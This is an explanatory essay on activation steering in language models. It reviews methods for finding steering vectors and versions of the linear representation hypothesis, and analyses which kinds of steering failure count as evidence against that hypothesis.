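# What steering failures imply for the linear representation hypothesis

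## How steering works and why it is linked to linear representation

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state. The vector is meant to make some concept or behaviour, such as flattery or refusal, more or less likely in the output. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store concepts as directions in the space of these internal states, and researchers often cite it to explain why steering should work. Braun (2025) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering vectors are effective on average, but that the size of the effect varies from one input to the next and the effect is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Some researchers take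 such failures as evidence against the hypothesis.

### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. It then mixes in some information about the token's position and passes the vector through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part, which processes each token's vector separately.

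*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a layer reads the vector it receives through a linear projection, computes something from it, and writes the result back by adding it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Below, "activation" means the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. An activation has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, and it can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

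This additive design makes steering easy to carry out. Anything an experimenter adds to the stream at layer 13 is available to every later layer, just as a real layer's output would be. According to Elhage and colleagues, it also stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and they saw hints that some components do remove information this way.

After the last layer the model computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

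p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_y is the logit of token y, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only two tokens and logits of 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Raising the first logit to 3 increases the first token's probability to about 0.88, and raising it to 4 increases the probability to about 0.95, so equal steps in a logit produce unequal steps in probability. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The readout is everything the layers after an intervention do to turn an activation into these probabilities.

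### Finding a direction

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to take a difference of averages. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote pairs of prompts that contain the same two-option question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The first prompt in each pair ends with the letter for the answer that shows the target behaviour, and the second ends with the letter for the opposite answer. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in both prompts, subtracted the second from the first, and averaged the differences over all pairs to get a mean-difference vector. Whatever the two prompts share should cancel in the subtraction, and averaging over hundreds of varied pairs should reduce the noise.

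Suppose that activations had only two entries. If the examples with the concept average (4, 3) and the examples without it average (1, 2), the mean-difference vector is

v = (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1).

A second way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. For a yes-or-no concept, a linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. A positive result means the probe classifies the concept as present. In the two-dimensional example, a probe might have weights (3, 1) and constant −10. Its score for an activation (x, y) is 3x + y − 10, which is +5 at the average of the positive examples, −5 at the average of the negative ones, and zero halfway between. Training could well produce other weights, because they depend on how the individual examples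 scatter around the averages. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers because they measure the model without changing it. The weights w give a direction that one can steer along, but training a probe does not test what the model does when an activation moves in that direction.

Both of these methods need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder does without them. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

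h ≈ b + Σ_i x_i W_i

Each W_i is a direction, usually called a feature, and each x_i gives the amount of it in this activation. Training pushes most of the x_i to zero. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known case, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased this feature's activation, the model's text shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

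*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the three methods produce different mathematical objects, even though all three return lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every activation in the toy space by ten. The mean-difference vector (3, 1) becomes (3, 10), but the probe weights (3, 1) must become (3, 0.1) for the probe to give the same scores. A vector that moves activations and a vector that measures them therefore transform in opposite ways, and they correspond to different exact versions of the hypothesis.

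### Adding the vector

Steering itself is one line of arithmetic:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and α is the multiplier that sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. For example, h could be the activation (2, 1) from the toy example, with the vector v = (3, 1) and the probe from above.

| α | Steered activation | Probe score |
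|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | (2, 1) | −3 |
| 1 | (5, 2) | +7 |
| 2 | (8, 3) | +17 |

The activation starts on the negative side. With α = 1 it passes the average positive example, which scores +5, and with α = 2 it is far beyond it. Each unit of α adds 10 to the score wherever the activation starts, so with α = 1 an activation already at (4, 3) would also gain 10 and end at +15. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation of the method because the added amount does not depend on how much of the behaviour the model already shows in that context, so α alone does not determine how the model will behave.

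In a real model the experimenter also has to choose where to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer in chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at α = 2 and advised against it at α = −2.

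In their multiple-choice tests on the larger model, adding a single vector sometimes changed the answers substantially. One of the behaviours was corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let developers change the system. On 50 questions not used to make the vector, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. The sycophancy vector had much less effect on the same kind of test. With α = 1, it slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Human readers and GPT-4 also judged the model's free text to be worse at larger multipliers, so the team limited the range of α.

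### Where the idea of linear concepts came from

The expectation that concepts are directions predates these models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) examined the word vectors in a small recurrent network, an earlier type of language model. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector. For example, the difference between "apple" and "apples" is close to the difference between "car" and "cars". To complete an analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", added the vector for "king", and looked for the nearest word, which was "queen". On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, their largest set of vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of 1% of the time.

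How well word vectors solved analogies depended on the test. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy questions but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied collection.

Word vectors are a model's input representations. Alain and Bengio looked for linear structure in later layers too, by training linear probes at every layer of image classifiers. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last layer they measured. Training had directly pushed only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the gradual improvement before it was a by-product. This was evidence that networks arrange information in a form that a linear classifier can use, but the experiment didn't test what happens when someone changes an activation.

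Steering provided that second kind of experiment. An early version from 2023, Activation Addition, took the difference between the activations of a single pair of prompts and added it to GPT-2-XL's activations during a run. Panickssery and colleagues describe this early method as inconsistent across behaviours and sensitive to the choice of prompt, and they averaged over hundreds of pairs partly to remedy this.

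These steps explain why researchers expect a concept to have a direction, but they involved older models, long since replaced, and cannot show that a particular concept in a current model has one. The name "linear representation hypothesis" spread even later. Lee and colleagues credit *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 Anthropic paper, with popularizing it, and they count 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

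### Why the hypothesis makes steering look as if it should work

Informally, the linear representation hypothesis is that language models represent high-level concepts as directions in a representation space (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*).

If sycophancy is a direction v, then the distance of an activation along v is the amount of sycophancy in it. Adding αv increases that amount, so later layers that get their information about sycophancy from this direction receive a larger value, and the output should become more sycophantic. Park, Choe and Veitch write in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, a workshop version of their work, that if the hypothesis were true, one might hope to control a model by intervening along its concept directions. Others describe a stronger dependence. Braun treats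 the hypothesis as the basis for steering vectors, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that read and edit activations, describes the whole field as built on it.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect directions, at least at the end of the network. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the way a model computes its logits. The logit of a token y in a context x is an inner product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a vector that belongs to the token. In the ratio of two probabilities the softmax denominator cancels, which leaves

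ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

Suppose that the odds of "king" against "queen" match the odds of "man" against "woman" in every context that leaves the gender open. The two difference vectors then have the same inner product with the final activations of all those contexts, so they point the same way, apart from any component orthogonal to all those activations. Real text will often violate this strict condition. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second argument that gradient descent (the standard training procedure) aligns the difference vectors without this condition in a simplified version of the training problem.

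The derivation covers the token vectors and the final activation that is combined with them. Lee and colleagues object to the habit of citing such results to support claims about earlier layers. Steering usually adds a vector at these earlier layers, and that vector then has to pass through a long nonlinear readout.

The short argument makes two more assumptions. First, it assumes that v is the concept's direction, but an experimenter only has an estimate from a finite set of examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that such an estimate can pick up other factors that happen to occur with the concept in the data. Second, the argument assumes that if a model forms a linear representation of a concept, it uses that representation to produce its output. The first claim could be true without the second. Lee and colleagues separate the two because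 a probe can support the first, but testing the second takes an intervention.

A steering experiment tests all of this at once, so a failure can have several explanations. If adding v shifts the output as intended on most prompts but has no effect, or the opposite effect, on the rest, the model may not store the concept as a direction. It may also store the concept as a direction other than v, or respond to the right direction differently in different contexts.

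## Which versions of the hypothesis predict reliable steering

Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that "concepts are directions," is a family of claims, and that researchers often gather evidence for one claim and draw conclusions about another. Some of these claims imply that steering a model by adding a vector works on every prompt, while at least one implies nothing about steering.

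### Four exact claims

Suppose two texts differ only in one concept, such as a sentence about a king and the same sentence about a queen, and their activations at some layer are h₀ and h₁. The oldest version of the hypothesis claims that h₁ − h₀ equals the same vector v for every pair that differs in that concept. If this were exactly true, h₀ + v would equal h₁, so steering with α = 1 would give the later layers the same activation as the other text does. Those layers also use the activations of other tokens, so the experimenter would have to shift these too. The claim makes no prediction for α = 2, because h₀ + 2v need not be the activation of any text.

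Real pairs are less regular. Jiang and colleagues use a looser definition, in which all the differences must be positive multiples of one vector but can vary in length. In a toy space with v = (3, 1), one pair might go from (1, 2) to (4, 3), a difference of v, and another from (0, 5) to (6, 7), a difference of 2v. Adding v moves the first pair's starting point all the way to its endpoint, but the second's only halfway. So even with the right direction, no single α works for every input.

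Another claim is about decoding. Lee and colleagues count a concept as linearly represented at a given layer if some weights W and constant b keep the average error of a linear probe within a tolerance ε:

E[loss(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

Here y(x) is the true value of the concept in text x, and the average runs over a stated distribution of texts. Adding αv changes a yes-or-no probe's score by α(w·v) on every input. This follows from arithmetic in any network and doesn't show that the output changes. Suppose a model keeps two copies of a concept, one in each coordinate, and its later layers use only the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) could classify every text correctly, yet adding (1, 0) would not change any output. To show that the model uses the concept, Lee and colleagues also require that a specified intervention on the activation produce the corresponding change in the output.

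Decodability also depends on how the concept is described. Lee and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A steering vector for "black" in that model would have to point one way on Black's turns and the opposite way on White's, so no fixed vector could work, even though the model stores the board linearly.

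A further claim is that each activation is a sum of feature directions, h = b + Σ x_i W_i, the form sparse autoencoders use. Adding αW_i then gives a sum in which x_i is larger by α and every other coefficient is unchanged. Steering may still have side effects, for two reasons. When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be written as several sums, and according to Yao and colleagues, requiring sparsity reduces this ambiguity but does not generally remove it. The output also depends on how later layers recover the coefficients from the sum. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, which means that activations are such sums, from linear accessibility, which means that a linear probe can recover each feature.

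Accessibility is the more demanding of these properties. Suppose there are m features and at most k are active at once. With nonlinear decoding, it is enough for the number of dimensions to be proportional to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that with linear decoding, the number must grow roughly with the square of k. A model could therefore store features as sums in a space too small for linear probes to recover them all. Steering such a model along W_i would still raise x_i, but later layers would need a nonlinear computation to recover it, and the result could depend on which other features were active.

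Finally, a concept may occupy a subspace of more than one dimension. Yao and colleagues stress that this is still a linear claim, since an invertible linear map turns planes into planes just as it turns lines into lines. They cite circular representations of days and months as a case where no single direction suffices. If a concept has three values, located at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) in a plane, steering to the third value requires adding (0, 4) from the first but (−4, 4) from the second, so no fixed vector is right for both starting points.

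### Vectors that move and vectors that measure

In the toy example, multiplying one coordinate by ten changed the mean-difference vector and the probe in opposite ways. Yao and colleagues give the rule for any change of coordinates h' = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A displacement v is a difference between two activations, so it becomes Av. A probe w must give the same activation the same score after the change, so w'·h' = w·h. Therefore w' = A^(−T)w, where A^(−T) is the transpose of the inverse of A.

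We can check this with the toy example, in which v and w were both (3, 1). Let A be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds the second coordinate to the first. Its inverse transpose has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so

Av = (3 + 1, 1) = (4, 1)

A^(−T)w = (3, −3 + 1) = (3, −2).

The activation (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). Before adding its constant, the old probe computed 3·2 + 1·1 = 7, and the new one computes 3·3 − 2·1 = 7. The dot product of the probe and the displacement is still 10, but the two vectors, which used to be identical, now point about 48 degrees apart.

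Suppose an experimenter steers along the probe weights in the new coordinates by adding (3, −2). This is the same as adding (5, −2) in the old coordinates, which is a different intervention from adding (3, 1). The mean-difference vector does not have this problem, because (4, 1) in the new coordinates is the same move as (3, 1) in the old ones. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule can turn every probe into a nonzero displacement and give the same displacement under all invertible changes of coordinates. Converting a probe into a displacement requires first choosing an inner product, which is a way of measuring lengths and angles.

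One can reply that an experimenter steers one trained model, whose coordinates are fixed. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of that model is a fact about it, but they want evidence from several training runs before anyone claims more. The reply seems right for steering, to an extent, because adding w to a given model is a well-defined operation and may well work. If it fails, that is evidence against treating the probe's weights as a displacement, but not against the decoding claim. How far apart the two directions are in real models has to be measured.

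A vector's length causes a similar confusion. Arditi and colleagues used a single mean-difference vector in two separate interventions on refusal. They added it to activations, which depends on its length, and they removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues argue that the combined conclusion, a single "refusal direction", is stronger than either result establishes. They also note that α isn't comparable between methods, because Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors across behaviours, whereas the earlier Activation Addition method kept their original length. A claim that the effect grows steadily with α therefore concerns one vector at one layer.

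### A version that guarantees steering

Park and colleagues connect the displacement, decoding and steering claims, and their definitions give the clearest prediction about adding a vector. They define a concept as something that can change in the output while everything else stays the same. For example, word pairs such as "king" and "queen" differ in the male-to-female concept. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English-to-French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently.

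Park and colleagues then define two directions for a concept C at the end of the network, one among the token vectors g(y) and one among the final activations f(x). The measuring direction w_C exists if g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of a single vector, w_C. The steering direction v_C exists if the same holds for f(x₁) − f(x₀), where x₀ and x₁ are contexts that give C different probabilities but agree on every separable concept. They prove that v_C·w_C is positive and that v_C·w_D is zero for any separable concept D.

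The steering result takes one more line. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) = k f(x)·w_C,

where k is a positive number that belongs to this word pair. Adding αv_C to f(x) adds αk(v_C·w_C), which is positive and grows in proportion to α. The log-odds of "King" against "king" depend on the direction for capitalization, and v_C has a product of zero with that direction, so they do not move. If a concept meets the definitions exactly, steering works on every input and leaves separable concepts alone.

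Pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so Park and colleagues compute v_C from w_C instead. This requires an inner product, for the reason Yao and colleagues give. The causal inner product of two vectors a and b is aᵀMb, with the matrix M chosen so that the measuring directions of separable concepts are orthogonal. Under this choice, v_C = M w_C. Suppose gender has the measuring direction (1, 0) and capitalization has (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) would change both, since its dot product with (1, 1) is 1. If M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the two directions are orthogonal under the causal inner product, and M(1, 0) = (1, −1). This vector has a dot product of 1 with the gender direction and 0 with the capitalization direction, so adding it changes gender alone.

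For a real model, Park and colleagues estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors. This assumes that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Many inner products are still valid under this assumption. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them, so they use the simplest.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested its theory on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with the concept's direction much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The paper also added the male-to-female vector to the final activation in steps of 0.1, in the context "Long live the". Without steering, the most likely next word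 was lower-case "king". It fell to third place at 0.1 and to fifth at 0.2. At 0.3, "queen" was in first place and "king" was no longer in the top five.

The measured orthogonality of separable concepts is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) found orthogonality practically everywhere, even where it should not occur. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway, and Lee and colleagues add that whitening, a rescaling by the covariance like the one in M, can produce orthogonality without causal separability.

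A more important limit is that the guarantee applies only at the last layer. Adding any vector u there changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by u·(g(queen) − g(king)). Because the logits are linear in the final activation, this shift is the same for every context x, whether or not gender has a linear representation. If a vector promotes a given word over another on some prompts and demotes it on others, the difference must therefore arise in the layers after the intervention.

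Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers for future work. Lee and colleagues point out that experimenters get their best results in those layers. One broad study of a 28-layer model, for example, found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15. It is still an open problem why linear structure should show up more clearly in the middle of the network than at the end, where the theory applies.

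A definition of linear representation can also include the steering effect itself. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such a definition to Park and colleagues. One of its conditions is that adding a positive multiple of an attribute's direction makes the attribute more probable. If this condition covers every activation, a single input on which steering makes the attribute less probable shows that the vector is not a linear representation. The claim that a vector is a linear representation is then easy to refute, but it no longer explains why steering works when it does.

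### Some concepts or nearly all

Each of these claims concerns a single concept. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features linearly, from a strong one, that they represent all or the vast majority linearly. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported and the strong one much more speculative.

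The weak hypothesis makes no prediction about any particular concept, so if steering for sycophancy fails, a defender can answer that sycophancy is not one of the linear features. Lee and colleagues criticize the usual statement of the hypothesis for this reason, and they propose naming the model, layer, feature and data each time. The strong hypothesis is easier to challenge, and they list published counterexamples, including a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. Even the strong hypothesis does not entail reliable steering, because a model could store every concept as a direction and still respond unevenly to some of those directions.

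Braun asks separately how many concepts are linear and which properties each one's direction has. At minimum, an activation's position along a direction correlates with the concept in some contexts. Braun's more demanding properties include universality (the same direction works in all contexts), scalability (moving further along it means more of the concept) and disentanglement (directions of different concepts are orthogonal). Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that all features have all of these properties, but that many have some of them over a useful range. Universality matters most for reliability, because without it a concept needs a different steering vector in each context.

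### Linear nearby or linear everywhere

Small steering effects are weak evidence for any of this. Let F(h) be the log-odds of the intended behaviour when the activation is h. If F is differentiable, then for small α

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α J(h)v,

where J(h) is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes at h. Almost any direction will therefore produce a change proportional to α if α is small enough, however the model stores the concept. This is local linearity. Global linearity requires J(h)v to be the same at every h. The function F(x, y) = xy shows how far apart the two can be. It is differentiable everywhere, but adding (1, 0) changes it by y, so the same vector raises F where y is positive and lowers it where y is negative.

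Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) use this distinction in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* to criticize earlier evidence for the hypothesis. Most of that evidence came from testing a direction in the same setting it was derived from, which they argue establishes only local linearity. They think a steering vector can carry over to new settings only if the global claim is true.

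Their appendix states that all continuous functions are locally linear, which is not quite right, because the function must also be differentiable. The absolute value |x| is continuous, but its slope jumps from −1 to +1 at zero, so no straight line approximates it there at any scale. The functions that make up language models are differentiable except at isolated kinks, so the argument still holds.

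The claim that carry-over requires global linearity is harder to accept. With F(x) = x³, moving from 0 to 1 raises F by 1 and moving from 2 to 3 raises it by 19, so the response is far from linear, but F never falls as x increases. A steering vector needs only this kind of response to always push in the intended direction, by varying amounts. Global linearity is necessary for the size of the effect to carry over as well. Tan and colleagues doubt that it is sufficient, because the concepts a model represents linearly may not be ones that people can name or that steering methods can extract.

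### Predictions side by side

The table covers the case where the experimenter has the exact direction and the starting text lacks the concept. "No prediction" means the claim is compatible with either outcome.

| Version | Average effect | Effect on every input | Steady growth with α | No side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant displacement between paired activations | Yes, at α = 1 | Yes, at α = 1 | No prediction | Yes, at α = 1 |
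| Parallel displacements of unequal length | Likely | Full effect only where α fits the input | No prediction | Only where α fits the input |
| Linear decodability | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Sum of feature directions | Only if later layers use the coefficient | Only if they use it the same way each time | In the coefficient, not necessarily in the output | In the coefficients, not necessarily in the output |
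| Subspace of several dimensions | Depends on the starting points | No, for a fixed vector | No prediction | No prediction |
| Park and colleagues' definitions, last layer only | Yes | Yes | Yes, in log-odds | Yes, for causally separable concepts |
| Local linearity of the readout | No prediction | No prediction | Only while α is small | No prediction |
| Global linearity of the readout | Yes, if v raises the behaviour anywhere | Yes, by the same amount | Yes, in log-odds | No prediction |

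## What counts as a steering failure, and the argument built on it

Researchers call at least five different results of steering "failures". A steering vector can have little effect on average, push some inputs the wrong way, stop working when the prompt changes, damage the rest of the output, or have an effect that does not grow steadily with the multiplier α. Different versions of the linear representation hypothesis rule out different results on this list, so a failure is evidence about the hypothesis only once we know which kind of failure it is.

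### Weak average effects

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only the function vector method adds a vector to an activation. DoLa compares token probabilities between layers, and task vectors replace the activation. To make a function vector, an experimenter gives the model prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as words and their antonyms, then averages each selected attention head's output over these prompts and sums the averages. Adding this sum to an activation should make the model perform the task on a prompt that contains no examples.

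Da Silva and colleagues compared each steered model on 11 tasks with the same model given five examples in its prompt. With the usual settings, steering reached 90% of the five-example accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over the number of heads and the multiplier raised this to 52%. Even then, about a quarter of the combinations had less than half the five-example accuracy.

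The search mattered a great deal in some cases. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for naming a country's capital did not work until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The original work on the method had found that about ten heads were enough in a different model. An experimenter who stopped at ten in the Mistral model would have recorded a failure caused by using too few heads, not by how the model represents capitals.

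*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting the model to include a concept, using 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, mean-difference vectors 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features 0.165.

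The figure for sparse autoencoders now looks too low. The benchmark's concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of the features, and Wu and colleagues suspected that poor descriptions were part of the problem. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For several sites, steering with the matched features scored below prompting but about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had averaged about 0.6 on the same Gemma model. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, so their result shows that some features steer well when they are labeled correctly, but not that most do.

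*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) also found large differences in how well steering works for different concepts. Billa wrote families of prompts with two possible one-token answers, made a mean-difference vector for one answer, and applied it to prompts whose correct answer was the other. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vector for a continent raised the probability of the target answer by as much as 0.77, while vectors for parity (odd or even) typically changed it by less than 0.01.

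Whether steering succeeded could also depend on the layer. When Billa steered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from "London" to "Paris", the vector had no effect at the middle layer, where experimenters often steer, but redirected the model's completions at a late layer. Layer choice can't fully explain weak effects, though, because Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again for their worst-performing behaviours and almost always found the same best layer as before.

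### Reversed effects on some inputs

A steering vector can have a positive average effect even if it lowers the score on many inputs. If it raises the score by 3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the mean effect is +1, and the vector appears to work.

In 2024, Tan and colleagues published the first analysis of how steering affects individual inputs. They tested 40 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, mostly with sets of 1,000 questions that a language model had written. Each question had two lettered options, and the score was the logit of the letter for the target behaviour minus the logit of the other letter. They measured this score at seven multipliers of the steering vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, should be positive, but in several datasets it was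 negative for almost half the questions.

Reversals can come from the score itself, so they don't prove that the model responds to the vector differently on different inputs. Suppose a vector raises the logit of "A" relative to "B" by 2 on every question, and raises the logit of whichever answer shows the behaviour by another 0.5. When "A" is the target answer, the measured effect is 2 + 0.5 = +2.5. When "B" is the target, it is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. If "A" is the target on half the questions, steering appears to reverse on the other half, even though the vector has the same two effects every time.

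Tan and colleagues did find such biases. In some datasets, much of the variation between questions depended on whether the target answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No". This bias remained even though they had balanced these options when they made the vectors, so that any simple contribution from the letter should have cancelled in the average. In other datasets, neither the letter nor the word explained most of the variation.

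### Vectors that do not carry over to new prompts

In the same experiment, Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors transfer to different prompts. They made vectors under a neutral system message and applied them after adding text for or against the behaviour to the user's prompt. For a behaviour about not being watched, for example, the added text could be "You believe you are being watched by humans." In a harder test, they made the vector under a system message that encouraged the behaviour and applied it to user prompts that discouraged it, or the other way round. They gave all the vectors for a behaviour the same length so that none could look better merely by being longer.

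Steering mostly carried over, but it worked less well than in the original setting. The rank correlation between a behaviour's steerability in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours and would be 1 even if every effect had shrunk by half, so it doesn't show that the effects stayed the same size.

Transfer also tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, although the relationship was weak. This is inconvenient because people usually want to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

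### Damage, and effects that rise and then fall

A steering vector can produce the intended concept but make the rest of the reply worse. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and found that, with every steering method, higher strengths made the replies less relevant to the instruction.

Billa measured the side effects of adding a vector by how much it shifted the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. He used the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. He then divided the intended change in probability by this side effect. For arithmetic prompts in the smaller Gemma model, the ratio was 0.84 at the layer his method recommended, about nine times the 0.094 at the middle layer.

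A different problem arises when stronger steering produces less of the concept itself. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each model. At the earlier layer, the concept score rose with steering strength and then fell, while at the later layer it more or less kept rising. Only the fall needs an explanation in terms of the model. A levelling-off could come from the scale, because no reply can score above 2.

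A single-number summary can make this pattern look like a weak effect. If a score is 0 at α = −1, 1 at α = 0 and 0 at α = 1, the best-fitting straight line is flat, and an experimenter who looks only at the slope would conclude that the vector does nothing.

### The argument from failure to non-linearity

In his thesis, Braun tests mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours and concludes that they are unreliable because a fixed vector is too simple to approximate representations that are often non-linear. In the abstract, he more cautiously writes that steering is unreliable when the steering direction does not approximate the behaviour's representation well. This would also hold for a perfectly linear representation whose direction the experimenter had estimated badly.

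Written out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. If a concept is a single direction, adding that direction changes the concept reliably.
2. The vector used is that direction.
3. The later layers respond to it in the same way on every input.
4. The steered activation stays in the range where the model works normally.
5. The output measure tracks the concept.
6. The model has the concept that the experimenter named.
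7. Steering is unreliable.

Therefore, the concept is not a single direction.

Even a perfect direction will not change the output reliably if later layers respond to it unevenly or the activation ends up in an unusual region, so premise 1 also needs the two premises that follow the vector premise. We can defend only the claim that steering is reliable if the concept is a single direction and premises 2 to 6 are all true. Unreliable steering therefore implies only that at least one of the six premises is false, and that premise may not be the linear claim.

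To reach the conclusion, a critic needs separate evidence for each of the other five premises. Even if premises 2 to 6 each have a 90% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The critic also has to choose a version of the hypothesis. Premise 1 does not hold if "linear" means only that a linear probe can decode a concept, and it is a theorem only under Park and colleagues' definitions for the last layer.

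### Which premise each failure puts in doubt

| Failure | Premises most in doubt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weak average effect | 2 and 6 | The vector may be wrong for this layer, or the model may lack the named concept |
| Reversed effect on some inputs | 3, or 5 if the target answer changes its letter or wording | An identical response to the vector cannot favour a given word on one input and disfavour it on another |
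| No transfer to new prompts | 2 and 3 | The vector may contain traces of the old prompts, or the new prompts may change the response to it |
| Damage to fluency or other abilities | 4 | A large addition can take the activation outside the range that real text produces |
| Effect that rises and then falls | 4 | The vector works until the activation has moved too far |

The best evidence that the choice of vector (premise 2) can be at fault comes from a comparison in the AxBench study. Wu and colleagues used their vectors both to detect concepts and to steer. They measured detection by the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. To steer, they added the vector at a strength tuned for each concept, and they did this the same way however they had found the vector.

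| Vector | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |

The three directions detect concepts almost equally well, but one steers more than five times as well as another. A critic who had tried only probes might have concluded that these concepts have no direction to steer along. The trained vector may not be the concept's true direction, because training optimized its effect on the output, but its score shows that a single direction can steer better than the probe's does.

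*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also reports a gap between detecting and steering in applied work, in this case on language models' medical errors. It says there is disagreement about whether models use the information that probes find.

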